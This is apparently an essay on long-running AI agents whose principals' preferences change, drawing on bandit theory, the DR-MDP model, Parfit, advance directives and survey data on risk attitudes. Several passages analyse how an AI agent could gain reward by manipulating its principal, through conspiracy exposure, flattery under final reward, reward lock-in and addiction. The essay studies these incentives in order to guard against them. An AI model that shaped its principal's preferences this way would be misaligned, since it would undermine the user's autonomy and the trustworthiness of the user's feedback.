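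Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, study an agent that picks one of K options in each of T rounds and sees only the reward of the option it picked. The widow's agent would be in this position if it arranged one outing a week for her and learned only how she liked that one. Each option has an average reward between 0 and 1, which may jump or creep. The limit is on the total change V, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any option's average. No method can guarantee regret lower than a constant times

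(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

and Besbes and colleagues give a method that nearly achieves this. When preferences are fixed, known methods achieve regret of order √T, which is much smaller over a long task.

The powers come from choosing how much of the past to use. If the agent averages its last n observations, random noise leaves an error of about 1/√n, while the truth moves by about nV/T over those n rounds. The two errors are equal when n is about (T/V)^(2/3), which makes the loss per round about (V/T)^(1/3). The same tradeoff applies to the robo-adviser, where the bias shrinks with the square root of the interval but the estimate goes stale in proportion to the interval, so a power of two-thirds appears in both results.

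Three simple ways for an agent to forget are to start afresh at regular intervals, to use only a recent window of observations, and to give older observations less weight. Wei and Srivastava (2021) show in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that all three achieve the best possible order of regret. A long-running agent that weighs all of its principal's past remarks equally uses none of these methods.

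The strength of the guarantee depends on how V grows as the task gets longer. If the principal changes by a fixed total amount, making eight times as many decisions halves the average loss. If she keeps changing at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T and the average loss never falls. V adds up every change, including changes that are later reversed, so a saver who grows nervous in every crash and recovers afterwards adds to it each time. His agent's average loss may still be small, but more experience won't remove it.

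The agent also has to choose how fast to forget without knowing V. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (October 2026) gives sharp bounds for agents that are told the amount of change in advance, but it leaves open the general case in which the agent is not told and the rewards contain little noise.

### When the agent sees only what the principal does

These guarantees assume that the agent sees how well each choice turned out. Often it sees only what the principal asks for, and she may still be learning what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a robot that sees a person's requests but not her rewards. If she knows her preferences and makes only random mistakes, the robot can do whatever she has asked for most often, and its total regret stays finite no matter how long they interact.

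The same rule can fail if the widow is still learning what she likes. Suppose she tries a day centre once, on a bad day, and asks for home visits from then on. An agent that always arranges her most frequent request will never send her back, so neither of them finds out that she would usually enjoy it. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and a robot can get stuck like this for good, with regret that grows in proportion to time. In their model, the person's tastes stay fixed and only her knowledge of them changes. They also prove that the robot can avoid this by retrying every option from time to time, at a decreasing rate, as long as she most often asks for whatever has pleased her most so far.

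*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a human whose preferences change. In each round, the human knows her current preference and takes an action. An assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward. Her preference may change every round, with no limit on the total change, but nothing that happens during play can affect the sequence of preferences.

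The benchmark is the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight, one turning her preferences into actions and the other turning her actions into responses. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient methods that earn at least 63% of what that pair would earn, minus a shortfall that grows as T^(3/4), or as √T if she and the agent agree on a code beforehand. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage in general unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are the same.

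So the human and the assistant can learn a common language for preferences that keep changing. But the human sends a new signal before each of the assistant's actions, which amounts to a check-in every time. This is more like a chat than the chemist's project, where the agent may act for three weeks on one message. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list longer interactions under a single preference as a possible extension.

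They also show what happens if preferences can change in response to earlier rounds. Suppose there are three possible preferences but only two signals, and the pair earns a reward only when the assistant guesses the current preference. Over all the rounds, at least one preference comes up no more than a third of the time, so a code for the other two would have been right in at least two-thirds of the rounds. But an opponent who has watched every earlier round can always pick a preference that the pair will get right at most half the time. The difference is a sixth, so over 600 rounds the pair loses at least 100 rewards compared with the best code, whatever method it uses.

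Over months of contact, a principal's preferences probably respond to what the agent does. The saver's fear depends on how much he has lost, which depends on how much his agent put into shares. The widow may grow attached to a carer the agent happened to choose. The guarantee covers only preference sequences fixed in advance, so it does not apply to preferences the agent helped to form. The results in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* are similarly restricted and would need new definitions before they could apply to an environment that reacts to the agent. Whether an agent should follow preferences it helped to form is a separate question.

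The proof of the loss, however, depends on an opponent who picks the worst preference every time, and people do not change their minds to confuse their agents. Someone whose preferences change in a regular way may be quite easy to follow. In the robo-advising model, risk aversion depends partly on the economy, and the adviser can track that part without asking because it knows the pattern.

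## Which preferences should count after the principal has changed

An agent that could read its principal's preferences perfectly at every moment would still have to decide which of them to act on. Carroll and colleagues introduce this problem through an example in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food. The assistant knows both preferences, but that knowledge does not settle whether it should place the order.

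In a second version of the story, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat better. So it soothes her and supports her bad diet. She ends up content and endorses what it did, although the outcome would have horrified her at the start. The learning guarantees for changing preferences do not cover this case, because they assume that the agent does not affect what the person comes to want.

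### A model in which the reward function can change

In a standard Markov decision process the state changes and the reward function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues propose a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, with five parts:

- a set of states s of the outside world
- a set of cognitive states θ, each covering whatever in the person affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and moods
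- a set of actions a
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next s and the next θ, given the present s and θ and the agent's action
- a reward function for each θ, written here as R(s, a, s′; θ)

Because the action appears in the transition rule, the agent can change the person as well as the world. We can use any θ to score any step, including steps when the person is in a different state of mind. For example, in January the widow has a view about where she should live in June, even though her view will have changed by then.

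Treating the person's state of mind as part of the state of the world and keeping a single reward function does not settle which of her evaluations counts. The modeller still has to choose one number for a step that the widow scores differently in January and in June. If he uses her June score for what happens in June, he has already assumed that her evaluation at the time is the one that counts.

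A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal with respect to a given θ if it has the highest expected total score when every step is scored using that θ. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. If the cheapest electrolyte were also the safest, the chemist's change of mind in April would create no ambiguity, since the same work would be best by both standards.

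The paper's main example is ambiguous because what the AI system should do depends on which of Bob's preferences count. At each step, the system either exposes Bob to conspiracy theories or does nothing. Exposure turns him into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. Ordinary Bob rates exposure at −100 and doing nothing at +10. As a believer, he rates exposure at +100 and doing nothing at −100. The system should never expose him if his ordinary preferences count, even if he has become a believer, but should always expose him if his preferences as a believer count.

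### Scoring by the present, the end or the beginning

To get any recommendation out of the model, someone has to choose which θ scores each step. Let the horizon n be the number of steps that the agent's objective counts. The three simplest objectives are the expected values of these sums, with t running from 0 to n − 1:

Real-time reward: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Final reward: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₙ)

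Initial reward: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

For a Bob who starts in his ordinary state, they give the following totals.

| Horizon | Never expose him (any objective) | Always expose him, real-time | Always expose him, final | Always expose him, initial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 | 300 | −300 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

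The case for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment is the best judge of it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. Yet under this objective, the best policy from three steps onwards is to convert Bob, even though he did not want that at the start.

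Even if Bob hates the idea enough to rate it −1,000 rather than −100, the real-time reward policy still converts him once the horizon reaches 13 steps. Ordinary Bob could raise his objection in proportion to the horizon so that conversion never increases total reward. But Bob the believer could then raise his ratings in response, and the escalation would continue indefinitely.

Real-time reward can even favour something that the person rejects in every state of mind. Suppose someone rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, but after being influenced rates them at 25 and 20. She would rather be left alone in both cases. Over ten steps, leaving her alone gives a total of 50, while influencing her at every step except the last gives 185. Adding up the ratings assumes that a point means the same in both states of mind, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

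Final reward is appealing because people often judge things better in hindsight. But it ignores every earlier evaluation, so the system converts Bob even when it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training language models on human feedback. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that wins them over by flattery or hiding information can score well.

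Initial reward is meant to remove the agent's incentive to change preferences, because the changed preferences will never count. It protects Bob if he starts out in his ordinary state. If he starts as a believer, however, the agent's best policy is to keep him one and to convert him again if he recovers. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again at intervals may not help, because if the agent has kept him a believer, he will say he wants to remain one. Check-ins have the same problem, since they reveal what the principal wants now but not whether the agent made her want it.

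An agent that follows the principal's initial preferences can also change them by accident. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. Because of this ambition, he initially gives poetry a high score, so the agent pushes him into it. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and rates every step at −10, but the agent keeps encouraging him because it still follows his initial preferences.

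In the three running cases, each objective recommends some sensible work but also gives the agent something to gain from influence.

| Objective | Chemist | Saver | Widow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Rank by fire safety from April. The agent gains if its reports keep her interested in cost, where results come more easily | Sell when he is frightened. The agent gains if he rarely looks at his balance | Arrange the move. The agent gains if she learns to expect little |
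| Final | The agent gains if the last report persuades her that she wanted whatever it found | The agent gains if he ends up satisfied with whatever he has at 65 | The agent gains if she settles wherever it has put her |
| Initial | Keep ordering cheap batches | Hold shares for twenty years | Keep refusing rooms, and keep her away from places where she might come to prefer company |

Real-time reward is objectionable almost entirely because the agent can influence its principal. Without that influence, it would be a reasonable rule, under which the agent would follow the principal's present wishes while keeping options open for later ones.

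### Five ways of limiting influence

By Carroll and colleagues' definition, an agent influences someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing, whether or not anyone intended the difference.

*Natural shifts reward* scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that time without the agent. She can then change her mind in her own way, and the agent gains nothing by steering her. But nobody observes this alternative history. Without an agent to book carers, the widow might have moved into a home in the autumn and liked it, or hated it. The objective also rules out helping people to improve on their natural course, and it doesn't solve Derek's case. He would have kept his ambition without the agent, so the agent still pushes him into poetry.

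Under *constrained real-time reward*, the agent considers only policies that leave the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without it, and chooses the one with the highest real-time reward. But almost any useful work over several months changes the person a little. A good report on electrolytes teaches the chemist something and may change what she values. In most of the paper's examples, this objective favours only inaction.

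*Myopic reward* counts only the next step, so the agent has no reason to gradually change anyone's preferences. But some influence increases reward immediately, and a myopic agent is bad at long tasks. If a step lasts a day, the agent would have no reason to send off a sample that takes three weeks to test.

*Privileged reward* scores everything by one chosen θ, such as the person's preferences when rested and well informed. That is fine if the judgments made in one state of mind are the right ones. But someone has to decide which state that is, and it may be one that nobody ever reaches. A policy can also lead the person away from the chosen θ, as happens in Derek's case if the chosen θ is his ambition.

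The last objective, *ParetoUD*, is the authors' own. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if every θ the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among these policies, the agent picks one for which no alternative among them is better for some θ without being worse for another. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but in every state of mind would rate either career above staying undecided, so the agent may encourage either. For Bob, however, inaction is the only unambiguously desirable policy.

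The test does better in the three running cases than for Bob. The chemist would welcome a cheap and safe electrolyte in January or April. Lower fees would please the saver in either mood, and a daily visitor would probably please the widow whether or not she still wanted to stay at home. The test is no help with the third cheap batch, the sale of the shares or the room in the care home, because one version of the principal objects to acting and that objection is enough to stop the agent. The test therefore favours whichever version wants the agent to do nothing. That may be the wrong version, since refusing a room can be as hard to reverse as accepting it.

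### How the horizon changes the incentive

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns a simple world with two possible reward functions and no randomness. The agent can reach a point where one action permanently changes the person from the first reward function to the second. If the long-run average real-time reward per step that the agent can earn after this change is higher, by a fixed margin, than the best it can earn without ever making the change, then every optimal policy includes the change when the horizon is long enough.

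The reason is that the agent loses a limited amount of reward by changing someone, but gains some at every step afterward. If it loses C and then gains g per step, the change raises its total reward when more than about C/g further steps remain. Suppose that an agent loses 50 points of approval by coaxing the saver into lower expectations, then gains one point a day. Its total approval is lower after a week but higher after six months. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because doing nothing restores him, but the arithmetic is similar. If the person is no easier to satisfy after the change, the theorem gives no reason to expect influence.

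Besides giving influence time to increase the agent's reward, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. An agent trained on episodes of ten steps cannot discover a manipulation that takes twenty. A longer horizon can also expose harms that a short one hides. Clickbait gets the next click but erodes the user's trust, so it looks worse when later clicks count too. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

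These effects can combine so that lengthening the horizon first creates an incentive to influence the principal and later removes it. In one constructed example, an agent that influences its principal loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while an agent that does nothing earns one point a step. Influence is the best choice only for horizons of six to fifteen steps. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait might likewise make it worthwhile to cultivate addiction, so a developer can't assume that either lengthening or shortening the horizon is safe.

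Whether an agent that works with its principal for months will try to change the principal's preferences depends on how far ahead its training rewarded it for planning. A model trained on ratings of single replies may flatter its user every day without any plan to change him. If developers instead reward agents for what clients think after half a year, slowly influencing those clients becomes a way to get more reward.

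The effective horizon can also be longer than it looks. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks one item at a time by its predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as how long the user keeps watching. If its predictions are good enough and its developers keep retraining it on the results, it approaches the policy that long-range planning would find. By the same reasoning, an agent that words each message to maximise the chance that a client renews next quarter has a horizon of at least a quarter.

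Months of contact also give the agent more ways to influence its principal. It may decide what the chemist reads, how the saver hears about a loss and whom the widow meets. More frequent check-ins reduce the harm from stale instructions, but if training rewards the agent for favorable answers from the principal, each check-in is another chance to elicit one. A developer could reduce that risk by having someone other than the agent write the questions.

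The argument so far is about incentives. Carroll and colleagues use small examples with numbers they chose, and they assume that the agent knows exactly how the person will change. They present the examples as proof that each objective can fail, and call for work with data from real people. Experiments are needed to show how often trained agents find and use such strategies.

### What the ratings leave out

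In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she rates nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. These ratings are the same as Bob's. Many people would stop the system that converts Bob and allow Diana's trainer, but a rule based only on the ratings must treat the two cases the same way.

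In practice, a developer has only the ratings that people give, and two people can give the same ratings for very different reasons. A full account of what Bob and Diana want could in principle show how they differ, but the developer doesn't have one. To treat their cases differently, an agent needs to know how each change came about.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that DR-MDPs let designers model and control preference change. It objects that ParetoUD, by requiring a policy to be safe for every preference, becomes trivial unless someone adds a standard for judging the changes themselves, and it proposes to address directly how to judge them. The criticism is fair for Bob but a little strong for Taylor, whom the rule does help. Keswani and colleagues ask whether to align a system with a person's latest moral preferences, an earlier set or some combination, and answer that it depends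 on why the preferences differ.

These responses do not refute the formal results, but they make the search for a single best formula look less promising. They also give an agent a reason to record what it told its principal before she changed her mind, because without that record nobody can later judge whether it informed or manipulated her.

A similar dispute is about nudges, small interventions that steer people's choices. As Carroll and colleagues recount, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person later judges that she is better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggests that she should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Paul and Sunstein's test has the same weakness as final reward. Pettigrew's is close to ParetoUD and would forbid the trainer to nudge Diana.

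### Whether past desires still give reasons

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks a similar question about a person deciding for himself. He considers a theory with these premises:

1. A person has most reason to do what will best fulfil his desires over his whole life.
2. It makes no difference when he has a desire.
3. He wants some things whether or not he will go on wanting them.

On this theory, a person may have strong reason to fulfil a desire he has lost. Parfit imagines that he has paid into a fund to preserve Venice for fifty years, and that his two strongest desires have been for the city to survive and to help save it. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. Because he has only a few years left, his new desires may never match the old ones in combined strength and duration. If they don't, the theory implies that it would be irrational for him to stop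 paying, even though he has no wish to continue and never will.

Defenders of the theory can reply that people may ignore a past desire if they lost it because they changed their minds about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds this plausible in most cases, but people also lose desires in other ways. From the age of seven until he was 24, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later wanted something else. He lost the desire without coming to think less of poetry. (Derek's story is adapted from this passage.) Most people would find it hard to believe that he now has a strong reason to write poems. If his past desires have no force because they are past, defenders have to explain why future desires, which are not present either, should have full force.

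An agent may often avoid the dispute by considering what kind of desire the brief expressed. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it then. Parfit observes that many desires for things we expect to enjoy are conditional in this way. The widow's wish to stay in her house was probably one of them, so it lapsed when she no longer wanted to stay. The saver's wish to provide for his children may not be conditional, and the agent could ask him at the start whether it is.

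The argument also qualifies the case for keeping options open, because calculations of option value count the principal's future tastes in full. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects to value wealth and security in twenty years. Parfit argues that if the man thinks those later values are worthless, he can't rationally give them the same weight as his present ones. Similarly, a 45-year-old saver who regards growing timid as a weakness might not want his agent to plan for that change. But if he expects to become wiser, and knows what he will then believe, he has in effect already changed his mind.

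A sceptical reply is that the young man has no special reason to think his present self is the one who is right. Parfit takes this seriously, but says that it commits its supporters to more than they want, because it is also a reason to give equal weight to the values of other people who are as likely to be right.

The argument so far concerns what a person has reason to do, not what someone acting for him may do. People who think his present desires are bad for him may still think it wrong to override them, because that would infringe his autonomy. This gives an agent a second reason to follow its principal's present wishes, which holds even if Parfit is wrong about the first.

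### Whether earlier wishes bind a person with dementia

The appeal to autonomy is less straightforward when someone can no longer make the decision. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who was sociable and plainly enjoyed her life. Suppose that before her illness she had signed a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment in such a condition, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics could cure. Dworkin held that her doctors should follow the directive. His argument has roughly four steps:

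1. People have experiential interests, in things that are good because they enjoy them, and critical interests, in what makes a life go well by their own convictions.
2. Critical interests generally matter more.
3. Margo can no longer form or revise such convictions, but the ones she had still determine what is good for her life as a whole.
4. Following her directive therefore serves her best interests as well as her autonomy.

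In *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, Bae explains the distinction with Dworkin's remarks on tastes. A person who plays golf for fun does not think others are making a mistake by not playing, whereas someone whose critical interests go unmet is genuinely worse off. This is why, for Dworkin, Margo's evident happiness does not settle whether to follow her directive. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* reports that he thought it crueller to ignore the directive than to follow it.

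In *Advance Care Planning*, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, Dworkin's best-known critic, gives three reasons to limit directives about dementia. People sign them without being properly informed, they are bad at predicting what life with dementia will be like, and following a directive may harm the person living with the disease. A supporter of Dworkin can answer the first two by asking for better-informed directives, and researchers can measure how far people's recorded wishes shift. The third is harder to answer, because even a well-informed directive would deprive a contented woman of her life for the sake of convictions she no longer has.

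A related objection concerns step 3, which treats Margo as one person with a single life. According to *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, a patient with severe dementia has at best weak psychological connections to the person who signed, which reduces the directive's authority. The philosopher Jeff McMahan reaches Dworkin's conclusion on different grounds, arguing that the earlier life was reasonably complete and had a unity that deserves respect. He also devised a harder case than Margo's, described in *Ethics of care challenge to advance directives for dementia patients* (2022). A proud, creative woman refuses life-saving treatment in advance, develops dementia, forgets the directive, catches pneumonia and says that she wants to live. To follow her directive, doctors would have to overrule a spoken wish, which Margo's doctors would not have to do.

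*On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek, 2022) discusses a 74-year-old Dutch woman whose life a geriatrician ended in 2016. She had written a euthanasia directive after her diagnosis and confirmed it a year before she died. By the end she did not understand that she was ill, and she was mostly anxious, angry and despairing. Someone could defend the doctor by pointing to the patient's suffering as well as her earlier wishes, so this case is a weaker test of Dworkin's view than the case of a happy patient like Margo would be.

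When a patient cannot decide for herself, the usual order of priority favours her earlier wishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, those deciding for her should honour her directive if there is one, otherwise work out what she would have chosen, and turn to her best interests if that cannot be worked out. The widow is frail but fully able to decide, so this order does not allow her agent to prefer last year's instruction to what she says today. If she later developed dementia and seemed happy in a care home that she had refused in writing, it would be disputed whether her refusal should still count. The agent should then refer the decision to whoever has legal authority to make it, because the brief cannot settle that dispute.

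### Binding oneself in advance

Alice stated a preference about food and also told her assistant how to treat her later instructions. Ethicists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero whose sailors tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The argument for honouring such a contract is that a person can foresee a time when her judgement will be worse, and if she asks for help against the orders she will give then, anyone who obeys those orders follows her worse judgement.

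Parfit accepts this for addiction, extreme stress or pain, and extraordinary temptation. If he has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, begging for one does not cancel the promise. But he reports a common view that a person whose judgement is unclouded can always release others from their commitments to her, even if the commitments say otherwise. He compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later contrary order. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

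Parfit also describes a possible exception. A young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it, and to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks. She may believe that the young man she made the promise to no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it.

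The wife's belief is understandable, but it would be dangerous for an AI agent to reason the same way. Parfit admits there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins. The wife can judge from years of marriage, while an agent may have only a brief and some messages. If the agent decided that its real principal was the earlier self who wrote the brief, no later instruction could correct it.

Alice's judgement may not be clouded in any of the ways Parfit describes, since fast food is not an extraordinary temptation. Her request could have a more ordinary explanation. Parfit also describes people who care less about the future than the present, and whose concern falls fastest over the near future. Suppose that Alice values a burger at 10 and the benefit of skipping it, which she feels a day later, at 15, and that she divides each value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Three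 days beforehand, the burger is worth 2.5 to her and skipping it is worth 3. On the evening itself, the burger is worth 10 and skipping it 7.5, so her choice flips even though she has learned nothing new. If she discounted by the same proportion for each day of delay, her choice would never flip.

The assistant could therefore ask what she would like for dinner next week. If she still wants fast food, she has probably given up the plan, and the assistant should drop the rule. If she would rather eat well next week, tonight's request looks like an exception. The assistant should then probably remind her that she had asked it to refuse, but still place the order, because on the common view she can release it from its promise to refuse. If she had asked for help with an addiction, the assistant would have better grounds to refuse.

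The saver's written acceptance of losses records that he understood the risk. It is not a Ulysses contract, because it does not require the agent to refuse an order to sell. He could have asked for something stronger, such as a week's delay on any sale ordered soon after a sharp fall. That would give his fear time to pass and still leave the decision to him, although prices might fall further during the week. The delay would not protect him if he could cancel it while panicking, so he would do better to agree that cancelling it also takes a week.

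## Repeated surveys of risk attitudes and moral choices

Whether the saver needs this kind of safeguard depends on how much people's attitudes really change. Psychologists and economists measure this by asking the same people the same questions again months or years later. The largest collection of results concerns willingness to take risks. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 long-running survey panels, with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference.

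Some of these measures are questions about how willing people are to take risks, either in general or in an area such as health or investment. Others are questions about how often people do something risky, such as how many times they drank alcohol in the past week. In behavioural tasks, people choose between options such as lotteries, and researchers infer their risk attitudes from the choices. For each measure, Bagaïni and colleagues calculated test-retest correlations, which compare people's answers on two dates. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. They obtained 74,264 correlations, over intervals of up to twenty years.

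### Separating noise from change

A low correlation between people's answers in two surveys can mean that people have changed or that the question measures them badly. Comparing shorter and longer gaps between surveys helps to tell these apart, because measurement error lowers the correlation as much after a month as after ten years, while real change lowers it further as time passes.

Replication Index's *Personality over time a historic review* (2021) gives an example in which religious values correlated at 0.75 after one year and 0.60 after twenty. In the simplest model, the correlation after t years is the reliability of the measure multiplied by sᵗ, where s is the stability of the underlying values from one year to the next. Dividing the twenty-year correlation by the one-year correlation gives s¹⁹ = 0.8, so s is 0.988 and the reliability is 0.76. Measurement error therefore explains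 nearly all of the gap between the one-year correlation and a perfect correlation of 1. Without that error, people's values would still correlate at about 0.79 after twenty years.

That model implies that the correlation eventually falls to zero, as if nothing about a person were permanent. Bagaïni and colleagues use a more flexible one, in which the correlation after t years is

reliability × (1 − change × (1 − stabilityᵗ)).

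Here "change" is the share of the real differences between people that can change, and "stability" is how much of that share carries over from one year to the next. The correlation never falls below reliability × (1 − change), however long the interval.

They estimate an average reliability of 0.61 for self-rated willingness to take risks, 0.60 for the reported frequency of risky acts, and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Correlations fall substantially as the interval grows, though less for the behavioural tasks, whose correlations start lower. The table applies the formula to two of these reliabilities. The other two parameters are illustrative: half of the real differences can change, and 70% of that half carries over each year.

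| | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying attitude, with no measurement error | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Given these numbers, an agent that took the answers at face value would think its principals' attitudes had changed a great deal within six months, when they had hardly changed. Noise is probably the bigger problem over a task as long as the chemist's, but real change also matters over the saver's twenty years.

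Bagaïni and colleagues found some change but also long-term stability in all three kinds of measure. A correlation that levels off favours the earlier model of return to a mean over the random walk, because we would expect that pattern if each person varies around their own level.

These reliabilities also mean that a single answer is weak evidence of someone's attitude. With a reliability of 0.61, error makes up 39% of the variance in people's answers. Even if a person's attitude has not changed, the difference between two of their answers has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.39), or 0.88 times the spread of answers across people. If that spread is 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation is about 1.8 points, or 2.4 points on a task with a reliability of 0.25. A robo-adviser that cut a saver's shares after every two-point drop would therefore often be responding to measurement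 error.

Averaging answers to several questions reduces noise, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several items were considerably more reliable than single questions. By the standard formula for combining measures, it would take about five behavioural tasks to match the reliability of one self-rating.

This may be a weaker reason than it seems for an agent to ask its principal directly instead of inferring her wishes from her choices, because the measures agree so poorly that they may not all measure the same thing. The average correlation between two measures of risk preference was 0.17, and between self-ratings and behavioural tasks it was 0.15. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

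*Measuring time and risk preferences* is also more favourable to choice tasks, reporting high reliability for two of them and describing individual characteristics as remarkably stable over time. The results matched people's own accounts of their financial decisions, but mostly not their accounts of decisions in other areas. A good lottery task might therefore help the saver's agent, but it would be of little use for judging whether the widow accepts the risk of a fall at home.

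Reliability also varies with the subject of the question. In reports of how often people do risky things, it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical matters. For self-ratings the range was narrower, from 0.52 for risks at work to 0.66 for risks in recreation. Self-ratings were more stable in middle age than in youth or old age, which makes the 45-year-old saver a better candidate for a long interval between check-ins than the 82-year-old widow. An agent should be careful about copying a number from any single survey, because unexplained differences between panels accounted for 18.8% of the variance in the correlations, compared with 6.8% for the length of the interval.

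Such data can also give a rough value for λ, the rate at which goals change. If an attitude stays fixed until it jumps to a random new position, the underlying correlation after time t is exp(−λt). On this model, λ for religious values is about 0.001 per month, about a fiftieth of the 0.05 in the earlier examples. By the square-root formula, the best interval in the $1,000 case would grow from one month to seven. This λ is probably too low for most tasks, because a brief contains many specific choices, and any of them can go out of date while the broad attitude behind them stays the same.

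### When everyone changes together

If every respondent became more cautious by the same amount between two surveys, the correlation between their earlier and later answers would not change, because their positions relative to one another would stay the same. To detect a shift like this, researchers also have to compare average answers.

In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger gave about 1,400 people choices between sooner and later payments, with real money at stake, over two years. The overall pattern of choices did not change, and correlations between individuals' earlier and later choices were high by the standards of the field. Some people's choices were unstable, and the researchers could not explain this from the participants' tax records.

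Attitudes to risk seem to be less steady when markets collapse. In *Time varying risk aversion*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2018) compared the answers of 666 clients of a large Italian bank in the summer of 2007 and in June 2009, after the financial crisis. The share who wanted "low return and no risk" rose from 16% to 43%. The clients also had to choose between a certain sum and an even chance of winning €10,000 or nothing, a gamble worth €5,000 on average. They would have given up an average of €973 of that value to avoid the risk in 2007, and €2,215 in 2009.

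They became cautious even if they had not lost money. Among the 295 with no losses on their financial investments, the average amount rose just as sharply, from €649 to €2,260. The increase was no smaller among pensioners and public employees, whose incomes were safe. An agent that monitored only its client's balance and income would not have predicted this change.

Guiso and colleagues suspect that fear changed the bank clients' answers. To test whether fear alone could have such an effect, they showed some students a five-minute torture scene from a horror film. These students would give up 27% more to avoid a gamble than students who had not seen it, and the effect came entirely from those who disliked horror films. This shows that fear can change people's answers even when their circumstances stay the same, though it can't show that it did so for the bank clients.

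Guiso and colleagues discuss a contrary study by Weber and co-authors, who surveyed customers of an online broker in England from September 2008 to June 2009. The customers became less willing to put money in shares, but their measured attitudes to risk did not change. Guiso and colleagues think the survey found no change because the crisis had already begun when it started. If they are right, an agent whose client wrote a brief during a crisis might see no change afterwards and wrongly conclude that the client's attitude was steady.

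After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the clients who reported wanting less risk than before also sold risky assets faster, at 5.2% a month compared with 2.1% for the other clients, although the difference was only marginally significant.

Nobody can tell from two surveys whether the caution eventually wore off, but it lasted longer than a brief panic, since share prices had begun to recover in February 2009, four months before the second survey. This persistence weakens the case for the week's delay that the saver might impose on his own sales. A week would stop him from acting on one bad morning, but after a crisis like this one he would probably still want to sell when the week was over. The persistence also complicates the robo-advising result, because waiting for good and bad months to cancel out helps less if the fear outlasts the fall in prices.

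Events in a client's private life may also shift their attitudes, but not always in the direction an agent would guess. Bokern and Riedl (2023) linked Dutch population records to people's stated preferences and to their choices with real money. Recent divorce was associated with less risk-taking in the real-money choices, and recent parenthood with more. Recent marriage was not associated with a change in risk attitudes or patience. Because these are only associations, an agent that learned of a birth would have a reason to ask its client about risk, but not to adjust the portfolio on its own.

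### Unstable answers and changed rules

Moral choices can vary within days. People in the kidney-allocation study reversed 6–20% of their repeated choices, and Keswani and colleagues also tried to find out whether the rules behind those choices had changed. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, such as years of life gained, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that participants would not recognise them.

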